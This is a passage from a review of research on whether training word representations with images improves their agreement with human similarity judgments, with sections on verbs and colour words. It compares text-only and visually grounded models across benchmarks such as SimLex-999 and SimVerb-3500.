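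The best evidence that vision contributes is that concrete words gained more than abstract ones. The map raised GloVe's score from 40.2 to 59.2 on the most concrete quarter of SimLex-999, and from 43.3 to 54.6 on the most abstract quarter. When Shahmohammadi and colleagues replaced the linear map with two non-linear layers, which let the images reshape the space more freely, the score rose further on concrete pairs, to 64.6, and fell on abstract pairs, to 49.6. A general repair of GloVe seems unlikely to favour concrete words in this way. Shahmohammadi and colleagues read the gain on abstract pairs as support for the theory that abstract words get their grounding indirectly, through concrete ones, but a general repair explains that gain at least as well. With the linear map, concrete pairs gained about eight points more than abstract pairs. That extra gain is the part most likely to come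 from the images, though even this is uncertain.

### Images against the text of their captions

In *Seeing the advantage*, Merkx, Frank and Ernestus (2022) trained a network to match 123,287 photographs with their 605,495 captions. They built each word's vector by adding up the network's internal states wherever the word occurred. Captions describe visible things, so a model can learn about the visible world just by reading them. To control for this, the researchers also trained word2vec, fastText and GloVe on the same captions without the photographs.

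The visually trained vectors did best on WordSim-353, by a wide margin, and on the most concrete quarter of SimLex-999. FastText and word2vec did better on SimLex-999 as a whole and, surprisingly, on MEN, whose words all come from image labels. The visually trained vectors did notably worse than the controls on rare words, where the captions covered only 204 of the 2,034 pairs.

Merkx and colleagues also used partial correlations to test whether the visually trained vectors explain any variation in the human ratings that a text-only model does not. The vectors did so on nearly every benchmark when the text-only model had learned from the same captions. When the researchers also controlled for vectors trained on 100 billion to 840 billion words, the visually trained vectors still explained a significant extra share of the variation on MEN and on the most concrete quarter of SimLex-999.

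Merkx and colleagues' second test used reaction times from the Semantic Priming Project, in which people saw one word and then another, and either read the second aloud or decided whether it was a real word. People respond faster when the two words are related. Merkx and colleagues predicted 18,326 average response times from the similarity of the two words, after allowing for the length and frequency of the second word and a few other properties. They compared the predictions by the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which rewards a good fit and penalises extra variables.

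| Vectors, all trained on the same captions | Improvement in AIC over the baseline |
|---|---|
| Visually trained | 211 |
| fastText | 107 |
| GloVe | 45 |
| word2vec | 24 |

Adding the visually trained vectors significantly improved the fit even when the model already contained both the caption-trained and the large pretrained text vectors. An earlier study found that visual similarity matters only when the second word follows quickly, after 200 milliseconds, but Merkx and colleagues found no such difference between delays of 200 and 1,200 milliseconds. The data points share at most 1,661 second words, so they aren't independent and the significance levels are probably too optimistic. Even so, the gap of 104 between the visually trained vectors and fastText is large.

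Merkx and colleagues attribute the extra information to the images because the training material was otherwise the same, but the networks also differed. The visually trained model reads whole captions in order with an LSTM, while the three controls learn from nearby words in a window. Some of the advantage could therefore come from the architecture. An LSTM trained on the captions to predict the next word would have been a closer control.

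### Small models trained from scratch

Zhuang, Fedorenko and Andreas (2023) ran the most thorough of these experiments in *Visual Grounding Helps Learn Word Meanings in Low-Data Regimes*. They were interested in children, who learn words from far less text than language models do. They trained six-layer GPT-2-style networks from random weights on between 4,300 and 2.1 million image-caption pairs (64,000 to 32 million words of captions). At each dataset size, they varied only the network's input and training task.

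| Condition | Input | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences alone | captions | predict each next word |
| Images and single words | an image and one word of its caption at a time | match the word to the image (CLIP), or predict the word from the image (GIT) |
| Images and sentences | an image and its whole caption | match the caption to the image (CLIP), or predict each next word with the image as extra context (GIT) |
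| Words alone | one word at a time | predict the word from nothing, which teaches only word frequency |

The image vectors came from DINO, a vision network trained on photographs without labels or captions, so the concern about human categories in the earlier studies does not apply. Four runs from different starting weights in each main condition show how much scores vary by chance.

The researchers scored the models on MEN, limited to the 2,057 pairs whose words children usually know by age ten, and reported results from each model's best layer. Other tests asked whether a simple classifier could use the models' word representations to predict a word's properties (such as that apples are edible), its part of speech, or the relation between two words, such as synonymy or part and whole.

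Models trained on images paired with single words did better than models trained on sentences alone at relatedness and predicting properties, but only when data were scarce. With 50 million tokens (words and word pieces), the sentence-only models did as well or better. The models trained on images with single words did worse than the sentence-only models on relations between words and on verb pairs. On part of speech, they barely beat models that had learned only word frequency, which makes sense, since a photograph of a dog running doesn't show whether "dog" or "running" is the verb.

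Training on both images and full sentences failed to combine the advantages of each. The CLIP models got worse when they received whole captions, and the GIT models performed much like the sentence-only models, with little gain. Zhuang and colleagues also tried labels of up to three consecutive words and another architecture, Flamingo, in which image information adjusts the network's layers. Neither solved the problem.

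Zhuang and colleagues correlated the word-pair judgments of models that were trained on all 2.1 million training pairs and had similar scores on MEN. Two sentence-only models with different starting weights correlate at 0.96. A GIT model trained on images and sentences correlates with a sentence-only model at 0.95, which suggests that the images had little effect on its judgments. The CLIP model trained on images and single words correlates with the sentence-only model at only 0.70, although two such CLIP models correlate at 0.92.

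Models therefore learn different things from images and sentences, and combining the two should improve agreement with people. If two models agree equally well with people and correlate with each other at 0.70, averaging their standardised scores raises the agreement by a factor of about 2 / √(2 + 2 × 0.70) = 1.08, so 0.60 would become 0.65. At a correlation of 0.95 the factor is 1.01. This is a rough calculation for ordinary correlations, but it shows that the failure to combine the two sources came from the training methods.

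The pictures helped mainly with concrete words. For each MEN pair, the researchers measured how far the model's ranking was from the human ranking. Concreteness predicted closer agreement for the CLIP model trained on single words, but not for the sentence-only model. It was the best predictor of the four word properties tested, yet it accounted for only about 2% of the variation between pairs, too little to predict much about any particular pair.

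Two further tests used words in sentences. In one, the model had to assign a higher probability to "Wear your shoes" than to an altered version such as "Eat your shoes". In the other, a regression predicted people's brain responses to sentences from the model's vectors. Adding images to training didn't help on the first test. On the second, every model except CLIP reached about the same level with the full data, though Flamingo did better with small amounts of data.

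Changing the vision network had a modest effect. A newer version of DINO did slightly better, and a network trained to fill in missing parts of pictures did significantly worse. Letting the vision network keep learning during language training helped with relatedness and properties. A vision network with random weights did worse than the trained ones but still gave better than trivial results.

Training on single words does not quite remove all information about which words occur together, although Zhuang and colleagues say it does. If a caption mentions *dog* and *leash*, both words become labels for the same photograph, and training pulls both towards the same image vector. A model would learn from this that *dog* and *leash* are related even if the vision network were useless, and MEN measures relatedness. Some of the advantage on MEN may therefore come from co-occurrence, but not all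 of it, because the trained networks beat the random one.

### Matching words instead of sentences

The same researchers, Zhuang, Fedorenko and Andreas (2024), then built a method around these findings in *Lexicon-Level Contrastive Visual-Grounding Improves Language Modeling*. They train a network to predict the next word and, at the same time, to match words to images. The matching uses only the first layer, where each word's vector contains little information from its context, and they further limit that layer's attention to the two preceding tokens. The total loss is the next-word loss plus 0.3 times the matching loss.

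On relatedness and property prediction, this method beat sentence-only training at every data size, including the largest, where the earlier advantage had disappeared. On word relations and sentence contexts, it did slightly but significantly better with small datasets. On verb pairs, it did about as well as sentence-only training.

The researchers also mixed captioned images with ordinary text, either 5 or 15 million tokens of self-published books or 5 million tokens of speech to and by children. In this setting the method lowered perplexity by about 5%. Perplexity is roughly the number of words a model is choosing between when it predicts the next one, so a 5% drop would be from 100 to 95. The improvement was mostly on concrete words. Vokenization, which Zhuang and colleagues trained from scratch for this comparison, did better than the new method on relations between words.

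Zhuang and colleagues tested the design by changing the weight of the matching loss to 0.1 and to 1, removing the limit on context, moving the matching to the third layer, and matching whole captions instead of words. The full method generally did best, which supports their explanation that sentence context had crowded out the visual information in the earlier models.

### Small models of 2025 and 2026

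Much of the recent work comes from the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on an amount of text closer to what a child hears. In 2024 and 2025 it had a track for models that also learn from images. *Model Merging to Maintain Language-Only Performance in Developmentally Plausible Multimodal Models* (2025) describes the training data as 50 million words of plain text plus captioned images, up to 100 million words in all. *Augustinian BabyLM* (Bylinina, 2026) reports that most entries failed to beat the baselines and that the organisers have since dropped the track.

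These results are weaker evidence about images than they seem, because the captions count towards the word limit. A model trained with images therefore reads less ordinary text, and captions are a narrow kind of English. In *Loop Before You Leap* (2026), a control model trained on matched batches with the images removed scored 5.71 points below the original text-only model, so a large loss can arise without images. *EgoBabyVLM* (2026) used first-person video, in which speech and picture match only loosely. Training on both gave the text and image networks little or no benefit, and often made them worse.

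Bylinina added images to training without adding caption text. A language model normally starts with random word vectors. Bylinina replaced some of these with image vectors, averaged from 563,000 labelled regions of photographs, and then trained the model on about 10 million words of text. The vision networks had not been trained on captions either. The control model differed only in its starting vectors.

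By the end of training, each word's vector had a cosine similarity of only about 0.15 with its starting point. Some of the vectors' arrangement survived, since comparing the similarity matrices of the final vectors and the original image vectors gave 0.31, against 0.10 for the control. But when Bylinina subtracted the average vector first, these figures fell to 0.09 and 0.02, so a component common to all the words accounts for much of the apparent structure.

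Starting some word vectors from images made no difference on most standard tests, which are about grammar. It helped with the properties of objects. On a test of sentence pairs such as "A cucumber is green" and "A dune is green", the models with image vectors scored 2.2 to 2.9 points higher in each of three runs. The gain was larger for pairs of nouns that had both started from images (about 0.03 against 0.01 for the rest), but those nouns are also the common ones. After Bylinina matched the groups for frequency, the gains were nearly equal (0.012 and 0.010), so it is unclear whether the words with pictures are the ones that improved. To test this, she generated pictures for 1,155 more words, but they brought no further gain, probably because the resulting vectors were very similar to one another, with an average cosine of 0.71 against 0.002 for real photographs.

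Two studies from 2025 suggest that training on images can change how a model uses its knowledge without changing what it knows about word meaning. *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It* (Qin, Varghese and colleagues, 2025) compared language models with versions trained further on images. The image-trained versions often did better on written questions that depended on knowing, for instance, which things are kinds of animal, but their knowledge of the categories themselves was not significantly different. In *The Curious Case of Visual Grounding* (2025), a speech model trained with images became much better at recognising two recordings of the same word as alike, but synonyms became slightly less similar in its later layers, relative to other pairs.

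### Vision models trained on language

Other experiments add language to the training of vision networks. Simkova, Doerig and colleagues (2025), in *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space*, trained two sets of vision networks with the same design, images and starting weights. One set learned to name the category of a scene. The other learned to output the vector that a language model gives to the scene's caption. They then compared both sets with the judgments of 63 people, who had arranged 100 photographs on a screen, and separately 100 captions of those photographs, so that similar items lay close together.

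The average arrangements of the photographs and the captions correlated at 0.78. From the fourth layer onwards, the networks trained on language vectors fitted both kinds of judgment better than the networks trained on categories. They also fitted the photograph judgments, but not the caption judgments, better than the language vectors they were trained to reproduce. The measure is generous because Simkova and colleagues weighted the participants to match each network as closely as possible, then tested the match on held-out data. The items were whole scenes and sentences, so the result does not carry over directly to single words. A caption vector also holds more detail than a category name, so the advantage may come from that detail as much as from language.

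*What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (2026) gives language an even larger role. Vision-language models wrote captions for a set of images, and text embedding models turned the captions into vectors. Some of these vectors matched people's judgments of image similarity better than any of the visual features in the study did.

Visual and linguistic training are also less distinct than these designs assume. *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* (2026) tests vision networks on pictures of written words, with controls for spelling and appearance. Several of the networks had trained only on images, without labels or captions. If such networks learn word meanings, perhaps from signs and packaging in photographs, then image vectors may contain some linguistic information even when the network trained without captions.

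## Why verbs score low

In 2016 the best model trained on text alone reached a rank agreement of 0.36 with human ratings on SimVerb-3500, where individual raters agreed with one another at 0.84. Verbs also score lowest within SimLex-999, where raters followed the same instructions for every word class. The GloVe vectors that Shahmohammadi and colleagues started from score 0.43 on nouns, 0.62 on adjectives and 0.20 on verbs. Disagreement among raters can't explain the low verb score, since raters agree more closely on verbs than on nouns.

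### How far models have come

The 2016 figure comes from a skip-gram model whose neighbours for a verb were the words a parser links to it, such as its subject and object, instead of the words beside it. Text-only models have improved on it slowly. *Morph-fitting* (2017) gives 0.388 as the best score at the time for a model trained on running text. Later in 2017, Panchenko, Ruppert and colleagues, in *Building a Web-Scale Dependency-Parsed Corpus from Common Crawl*, tested how much more text would help. They counted each word's grammatical neighbours in collections of different sizes, using nearly the same method each time. Wikipedia alone gave 0.283, and Wikipedia with two other collections (about 7 billion words in all) gave 0.376. Using 252 billion words of web pages, nearly 40 times as much text, raised the score only to 0.404.

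| Vectors | Source of information | SimVerb-3500 |
|---|---|---|
| Skip-gram with grammatical neighbours (2016) | text | 0.36 |
| Counts of grammatical neighbours (2017) | 252 billion words of text | 0.40 |
| BERT with 24 layers, averaged over sentences (2020) | text | 0.43 |
| Skip-gram with one vector per part of speech (2026) | text | 0.37 |
| Best running-text model of 2017, adjusted afterwards | text and rules about word forms | 0.46 |
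| Vectors with no text statistics (2016) | WordNet and other handmade resources | 0.60 |
| Paraphrase-tuned vectors with constraints (2016) | text, paraphrases, linguistic constraints | 0.63 |

Some published scores are higher than those in the table. Wizwand's *SimVerb* page, which collects published results, lists a top score of 0.764 on the 3,000 test pairs but does not include what the system learned from. It also lists 0.552 for a "disjoint" setting, which in this literature usually means that researchers removed the benchmark's words from the resources used to tune the vectors. If it means that here, much of the top score comes from what those resources contain about the test verbs. GPT-4's ratings reached 0.81 on the full list, but they are not comparable with cosines.

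### Which verb pairs models get wrong

Gerz and colleagues split the benchmark in several ways to find out why scores were low. Every model did better on frequent verbs than on rare ones, and text-only models depended on frequency the most. Rare verbs can't explain much of the overall shortfall, though, because most of the benchmark's verbs are common.

Verbs also have many meanings. In the word lists used in Hartmann and Søgaard's *Limitations of cross-lingual learning from image search*, verbs average 9.18 WordNet senses and nouns 5.08. Gerz and colleagues found that text-only models did worse on verbs with more than five senses, while models that used handmade resources did substantially worse only on those with more than ten.

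Xue and colleagues removed one source of ambiguity by labelling every word in Wikipedia with its part of speech, so that the noun *run* and the verb *run* got separate vectors. This raised SimVerb-3500 scores by 0.016 to 0.033, depending on the settings. Most of the gain disappeared when they averaged each word's vectors back into one. But verbs rarely used as another part of speech also gained, so the labels must help in some other way as well. The improvement closes only a small part of the gap.

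The type of verb matters too. The table gives rank agreement within five large VerbNet classes.

| Verb class | Skip-gram, nearby words | Skip-gram, grammatical neighbours | Paraphrases and constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change of possession | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.74 |
| Psychological state | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.58 |
| Communication | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.67 |
| Change of state | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.62 |
| Motion | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.61 |

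Both text-only models scored lowest on motion verbs, which are among the easiest to see. Each class has only a little over 100 pairs, so every score has a margin of error of nearly 0.2 in either direction, and the order of the classes is uncertain.

Splitting the pairs by their relation in WordNet is more informative.

| Vectors | No relation (373 pairs) | Synonyms (306) | One verb more general than the other (800) | All 3,500 |
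|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skip-gram, grammatical neighbours | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Handmade resources only | 0.13 | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| Paraphrases and constraints | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.63 |

Gerz and colleagues left out opposites because people rate nearly all of them close to zero, which makes their order arbitrary. The text-only model trails the best model by about 0.1 within each relation but by 0.27 on the whole list. The whole-list score also depends on ranking synonyms above unrelated verbs and opposites, and this is apparently where the text-only model loses most. It ranks pairs within one relation tolerably well but can't distinguish between relations.

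The choice of pairs increases the effect of this weakness on the score. About 88% of the pairs in SimVerb-3500 come from a database of free associations, so the two verbs in most pairs are already associated. A model that has learned association will place the verbs in nearly all of these pairs close together. The untagged skip-gram vectors that Xue and colleagues scored at 0.27 on SimVerb-3500 reach 0.53 on YP-130, an older list of 130 verb pairs. Part of the low score is therefore due to the list rather than to verbs in general.

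### Which neighbouring words help

Xue and colleagues also trained skip-gram vectors on only the verbs and auxiliaries in the labelled Wikipedia text, which made up 16% of it. They then made two more versions of the text, one that restored each line's adverbs and one that restored the same number of random words from that line. The scores are for 100-dimensional vectors.

| Training text | SimVerb-3500, window of 1 | SimVerb-3500, window of 5 |
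|---|---|---|
| All words, labelled | 0.303 | 0.250 |
| Verbs only | 0.289 | 0.269 |
| Verbs and random words | 0.288 | 0.259 |
| Verbs and adverbs | 0.327 | 0.292 |

Verbs and adverbs together make up less than a fifth of the text, but they produced better verb vectors than the full text did. Xue and colleagues report no significance tests, but with the narrow window, the gap of 0.039 between adverbs and random words gives a Williams t of 3.9 if the two models correlate at 0.8, or 2.5 at 0.5.

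One possible explanation is that the nouns around a verb mostly reveal its topic. *Bake* and *eat* both occur with *bread*, although they name different acts. Adverbs may reveal more about the act itself, since people whisper softly and shout loudly. However, the experiment's text versions differ in how far the context window reaches in the original text as well as in which words it includes, because deleting words brings distant words together. In the verb-only text, a window of one reaches the next verb in the line, however far away it was.

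### Visually trained models on verbs

If the contexts a verb appears in mostly provide information about its topic, pictures might provide information about the action it describes. Pezzelle and colleagues compared BERT with five visually trained models on the 2,890 SimVerb-3500 pairs that their captioned sentences cover. They then repeated the comparison on the 210 pairs in which both verbs have a concreteness rating of at least 4 out of 5. The intervals in the last column are calculated from their scores.

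| Model | 2,890 pairs | 210 concrete pairs | 95% interval for the concrete pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (text only) | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.00 to 0.27 |
| UNITER | 0.39 | 0.12 | −0.01 to 0.25 |
| ViLBERT | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.02 to 0.28 |
| VisualBERT | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.00 to 0.26 |
| Vokenization | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.00 to 0.27 |
| LXMERT | 0.24 | 0.11 | −0.03 to 0.24 |

On the larger set, no visually trained model beats BERT, and the three closest score too near it to be told apart. Vokenization, the best of the six on the concrete benchmark MEN, is clearly behind BERT here. LXMERT scored lowest of the visually trained models. The version tested started from BERT's weights, but after training on captioned images it scored 0.24, barely above GloVe's 0.22.

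The models' ranking on the concrete pairs means very little. BERT's unrounded score of 0.1354 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0 to 0.27. Fisher's transformation turns the score into 0.136, with a standard error of 1/√(n − 3), which for 210 pairs is 1/√207 = 0.070. Since 1.96 standard errors is also 0.136, the interval runs from 0 to 0.272 on the transformed scale, and converting back gives 0 to 0.27. ViLBERT's lead over LXMERT, the largest gap in the column, gives a Williams t of only about 1 if the two models correlate at 0.8, so ViLBERT's top score is weak support for Pezzelle and colleagues' claim that it represents verbs well.

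The overall drop is better supported, because for every model except LXMERT the score on the larger set lies well above the interval. The pattern differs for concrete nouns. On the concrete part of SimLex-999, BERT lost only 0.03 and LXMERT gained 0.13. Pezzelle and colleagues conclude that all the models do poorly on very concrete verbs. Another possible explanation is that many of these pairs name related but different bodily acts, like *walk* and *crawl*, and have human ratings that lie close together. With only about ten raters per pair, the order of such ratings is unreliable.

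Pezzelle and colleagues sorted the verb pairs into five similarity groups, as they did for the other benchmarks. BERT put 31% of pairs in the same group as people did, ViLBERT 30% and Vokenization 29%, compared with 20% for guessing. All three models were wrong on 51% of the pairs, whereas independent errors would give about 34% (0.69 × 0.70 × 0.71). The models therefore tend to fail on the same verb pairs whether or not they were trained on images. Some overlap is expected because ViLBERT started from BERT, but the overlap still suggests that missing visual information is not the main problem.

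### Cases where images raised verb scores

Shahmohammadi and colleagues trained a linear map on captioned photographs. It raised GloVe's rank agreement with human ratings (times 100) from 19.6 to 34.6 on the 222 verb pairs of SimLex-999, and from 28.3 to 38.5 on SimVerb-3500. Both gains are too large to be chance, but they may not come from the images, because methods that use no images also improve GloVe a good deal.

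Three comparisons suggest that much of the verb gain comes from a general repair of the word vectors. Verbs gained 15 points on SimLex-999, more than adjectives (11.6) or nouns (10.3), even though photographs show objects more readily than actions. The fastText vectors, which needed less repair, rose only from 37.8 to 39.6 on SimVerb-3500. GloVe with the map scores 38.5, close to fastText without it.

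Shahmohammadi and colleagues also report scores for Picturebook, an earlier system that builds a word's vector from the pictures an image search returns for it. These vectors scored 48.2 on SimLex-999 nouns and 17.3 on verbs. Adding them to GloVe raised the noun score from 42.8 to 52.1 but the verb score only from 19.6 to 22.8, a gain too small to detect reliably on 222 verb pairs. The adjective score fell from 62.2 to 46.2.

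*Multimodal Grounding for Language Processing* (Beinborn, Botschen and Gurevych, 2018) reports the most encouraging result for verbs. For verbs with pictures, vectors that included visual information agreed better with the SimVerb-3500 ratings than GloVe did. The image vectors came from Google image search and from imSitu, a collection built to show actions, in which annotators linked each verb's participants to the picture. Encouraged by the imSitu results, Beinborn and colleagues recommended collecting pictures of verbs directly.

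Beinborn and colleagues were limited by image coverage. Of the 3,498 verb pairs they used, Google images covered 493 and imSitu covered 354. With 354 pairs, two models can be told apart only if their agreement with human ratings differs by about 0.06 to 0.10, depending on how strongly the models correlate with each other. Beinborn and colleagues also tried to predict image vectors for the remaining verbs from their text vectors, but the results on the full list were unsatisfactory. Even for verbs with images, agreement stayed well below the usual level for nouns.

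They then grouped pairs by embodiment, a human rating of how far a verb's meaning involves the body. Visual vectors did better on the 135 pairs with high embodiment, such as *fall* and *dive*, than on the 81 pairs with low embodiment, such as *know* and *decide*. Combined text and image vectors did better on the low-embodiment pairs. The image collections don't cover all of these pairs, so even fewer were scored. The direction of these differences makes sense, but their sizes are too uncertain to rely on.

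### Do pictures of a verb vary too much?

Beinborn and colleagues point out that a picture of an adult drinking beer and a picture of a zebra drinking water have little in common visually, though both show drinking. If the pictures for one verb differ this much, their average may contain little that is specific to the verb.

Hartmann and Søgaard measured this with image dispersion, the average cosine distance between all pairs of the n pictures collected for a word:

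d = 2 / (n(n − 1)) × Σ (1 − cos(iⱼ, iₖ)), summed over all pairs of pictures

The dispersion of a word's pictures is 0 when all the pictures have the same vector. With pictures from Google, the average was 0.60 for nouns, 0.66 for adjectives and 0.68 for verbs. In a 2017 preprint of the study, which used pictures from Bing, Hartmann and Søgaard found averages of 0.75 for nouns and 0.83 for verbs. Verbs averaged 0.08 higher than nouns in both collections.

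They also used image vectors to translate English words by finding the foreign word with the most similar pictures. The correct translation came first for 49% of nouns, 10% of adjectives and 2% of verbs. Text-based vectors did about equally well for all three classes, so the verbs themselves were not unusually hard to translate.

Variety alone is a poor explanation for such a steep fall. If 50 picture vectors were each scaled to length 1, their average would have a length of about 0.64 at the nouns' dispersion of 0.60 and 0.58 at the verbs' dispersion of 0.68, so pictures of a verb share only slightly less than pictures of a noun. Adjectives were almost as varied as verbs in the Bing pictures (0.82), but the method translated them correctly five times as often. The dispersions of individual nouns and verbs also overlap a great deal. With Google pictures, *animal* had a dispersion of 0.78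 and *vanish* only 0.43.

Pictures for a word can also be uniform but show the wrong thing. The adjective with the most uniform pictures in the Bing collection was *bold*, because 95% of them showed a mobile phone, the BlackBerry Bold. The low figure for *vanish* may have a similar cause, since Vanish is also a brand of stain remover. Hartmann and Søgaard note that the search engine often missed the intended part of speech, and suggest searching for words in context or taking pictures from captions. Some of the failure therefore comes from image search, and a collection like imSitu avoids that part.

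### Matching captions by their nouns

A model can learn to match captions to images while ignoring the verbs, even though captions put verbs in context. Under the CLIP objective with 512 images in a group, a model that can't tell the images apart has a loss of log 512 = 6.2. Suppose the caption is "A boy kicks a ball" and one other image in the group also shows a boy with a ball. A model that recognises only boys and balls narrows the choice to two images, which cuts its loss by almost nine tenths, to log 2 = 0.7. In most groups there will be no second boy with a ball, so the nouns alone identify the image and the verb doesn't reduce the loss further.

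Hendricks and Nematzadeh (2021), in *Probing Image-Language Transformers for Verb Understanding*, tested image-language models on 421 verbs. Their data set, SVO-Probes, pairs each sentence with an image that matches it and one that differs in the subject, the verb or the object. The model has to judge whether a sentence and an image match, and guessing gives 50% accuracy. Their base model, which closely resembles ViLBERT, was right 73.4% of the time when the object differed, 67.0% when the subject did and 60.8% when the verb did. Its margin over guessing was less than half as large for verbs as for objects. In a 2022 summary, they explain that a verb such as *catch* or *kick* requires a model to recognise how the objects in an image relate to each other, as well as which objects are there.

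The size of the deficit depends on the test. *Beyond Image-Text Matching* (2024) repeated the matching test on other implementations of such models, which averaged about 46% accuracy, worse than guessing. It then hid the verb in captions that matched their images and counted a model as correct if the verb was among its five best guesses. The models did much better. But the gap in "A boy ___ a ball" is easy to fill from the nouns, so a high score is evidence of visual understanding only if it falls when the image is removed.

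Matching by nouns explains why training on captioned images adds little to verb vectors. It doesn't explain why text-only vectors were poor at verbs, or why LXMERT lost so much of what BERT had learned.

### Motion and roles

A photograph shows only one moment of an action, so a person pictured between sitting and standing may be sitting down or standing up. A picture of two people exchanging a coat for money fits both *buy* and *sell*. To tell these verbs apart, a model would need information about the movement or about who plays which role.

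The role annotations in imSitu address the second need. Beinborn and colleagues found gains using its pictures, which fits the idea that better pictures of acts help. But they represented each verb by the average of its ordinary image vectors, so their results don't show what the role information would add.

Video is the obvious way to supply information about movement. A fair test would train one network on captioned clips and an identical one on single frames from the same clips, then score both on SimVerb-3500. A higher score for the first network, especially on the motion verbs where text-only models do worst, would support the explanation. *EgoBabyVLM* suggests that switching to video is not enough by itself. However, its speech and pictures are only loosely matched, so it is a weak test of what a model could learn from well-described clips, and its result is not a verb similarity score.

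### Abstract verbs

Many verbs, such as *know* and *decide*, name nothing visible, so pictures offer little help with them. SimVerb-3500 is the least concrete of the five benchmarks that Pezzelle and colleagues used, and MEN is the most concrete. This difference in concreteness accounts for some of how the benchmarks differ.

Abstractness does not explain the low scores in general, because models score no higher on verbs for visible actions. BERT and the visually trained models scored lower on concrete verb pairs than on the full list, and the two skip-gram models did worse on verbs of motion than on verbs for psychological states. On SimLex-999 as a whole, GloVe, which is trained only on text, scored slightly higher on the most abstract quarter of the pairs than on the most concrete quarter.

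### Judging the kind of act

The remaining explanation concerns the task the raters were given. Under the SimVerb-3500 guidelines, they were supposed to judge how close two verbs are in the kind of act they name, regardless of whether the acts look alike or tend to happen together. Raters gave *snooze / nap* 8.80 and *snore / snooze* 4.15. One photograph of a sleeping person could illustrate all three verbs, but snoring is a noise and the other two are kinds of sleep.

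People rate opposites such as *miss / catch* and *shrink / grow* among the least similar pairs in the benchmarks, but a picture may not show the difference. Missing and catching a ball look almost the same until the ball arrives, and a still picture of a plant can't show whether it is growing or shrinking. Opposites such as *stay / leave* are also hard to distinguish using text.

Vectors score much higher when researchers supply this missing information directly. In the study by Gerz and colleagues, adjusting paraphrase-tuned vectors to pull synonyms together and push opposites apart raised their score from 0.540 to 0.628 on SimVerb-3500, and from 0.590 to 0.727 on the SimLex-999 verbs. The gain on SimVerb-3500 is more than twice what Panchenko and colleagues got from using nearly 40 times as much text. It also fits the finding that text-only models lose most by failing to tell relations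 apart.

Verbs in the same category can still get low similarity ratings. Of the 1,378 SimVerb-3500 pairs whose verbs share a top-level VerbNet class, 603 were rated below 5 out of 10. VerbNet groups verbs partly by grammar, so its classes are broader than the categories raters had in mind. Gerz and colleagues suggest building specialised representations for finer classes.

If the benchmark mainly tests category-level judgment, visual training should help only if it changes a model's knowledge of categories. Qin and colleagues (2025) found that further training on images did not significantly change that knowledge. But their study covered kinds of things, such as animals, rather than kinds of acts, so it supports the explanation only by analogy. Results from small models trained from scratch also fit the explanation, since models that learned from images paired with single words did worse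 on verb pairs than models that learned from sentences.

Other human measures could show how much of the low score comes from the rating task. Majewska and colleagues (2021), in *Semantic Data Set from Human Clustering and Spatial Arrangement*, had people group verbs and arrange them in space rather than score pairs one at a time. A model that agreed well with these arrangements but poorly with SimVerb-3500 would have learned verb meanings reasonably well, and its low score would come mostly from how the pairs were chosen and what the raters were told.

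## Colour words

A model's score on colour words depends even more on the choice of human measure than its score on verbs does. People can rate how alike red and orange are, choose a name for a colour sample, or say what colour a carrot is. A model may match people well on one task and poorly on another. The usual benchmarks contain very few colour words, so they provide little evidence of how well a model matches people on them.

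### Eleven words and 55 pairs

Linguists usually count eleven basic colour terms in English: black, white, grey, red, orange, yellow, green, blue, purple, pink and brown. WordSim-353 has no pair of colour words. The copy of SimLex-999 on the dataset site Hugging Face displays 100 of the 111 adjective pairs, and none of these includes a colour word. MEN includes some because its vocabulary comes from image labels. But eleven terms form only 55 pairs (11 × 10 / 2), which is less than 2% of MEN's 3,000. A model that ordered those 55 pairs randomly and all the others correctly would still score about 0.98.

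A benchmark of only the 55 pairs would focus on colour but be very imprecise. By Fisher's transformation, a rank agreement of 0.50 on 55 independent pairs has a 95% interval of roughly 0.27 to 0.68. The real uncertainty is larger because the pairs aren't independent, since each term appears in ten of them. Adding less basic terms such as *turquoise* and *maroon* helps a little. Eighteen terms give 153 pairs, which narrows the interval for a score of 0.50 to about 0.37 to 0.61.

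Colour words are also hard to tell apart using text alone, because they fill the same slots in sentences. Almost any car, door or shirt that can be red can also be blue. In skip-gram training, these shared nouns make the vectors of colour words more similar. The model has to separate them using nouns that occur mostly with one colour, such as *blood* or *grass*. Fixed phrases interfere with this, since *red* in *red tape* does not describe the tape's colour.

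The rating task is also ambiguous for colour words. Any two of them belong to the same category, as *knife* and *fork* do, and the SimLex-999 instructions leave open how to rate such pairs.

### Adjectives as a substitute

Adjectives are the nearest broader group to colour words with published scores. *Illustrative Language Understanding* (Kiros, Chan and Hinton, 2018) reports rank agreement (times 100) on the SimLex-999 adjectives of 62.2 for GloVe, 11.7 for the Picturebook vectors and 46.2 for the two combined. With 111 pairs, the 95% interval for Picturebook's score runs from about −7 to 30, so it may be no better than chance. The fall from 62.2 to 46.2 is probably real, since the Williams test gives a t of at least 2.1 if the two sets of scores correlate at 0.5 or more.

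These scores are weak evidence about colour, however. Typical adjective pairs in SimLex-999 are *smart / intelligent* and *happy / cheerful*, and photographs seem unlikely to show the difference between them. Picturebook's image network had also learned to partly ignore colour. Kiros and colleagues trained one version to place pictures that look alike close together, and another to place pictures of the same kind of thing close together. The first would put a blue car near other blue cars, and the second would put it near cars of the same make in any colour. The second version did better on every part of SimLex-999 except verbs. The 11.7 on adjectives is its score, and the first version scored 11.1.

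Images don't always lower scores on adjectives. The linear map that Shahmohammadi and colleagues trained on captioned photographs raised GloVe's adjective score to 73.8, although much of that gain may come from a general improvement to GloVe.

### The typical colours of things

Pictures ought to help most with facts such as the colour of grass. In *Distributional Semantics in Technicolor*, Bruni, Boleda and colleagues (2012) tested this with 52 nouns that have one typical colour, such as *crow* (black), *parsley* (green) and *fog* (grey). For each noun, they ranked the eleven basic colour terms by cosine and recorded the rank of the correct colour. Guessing would put the correct colour first for about five of the 52 nouns.

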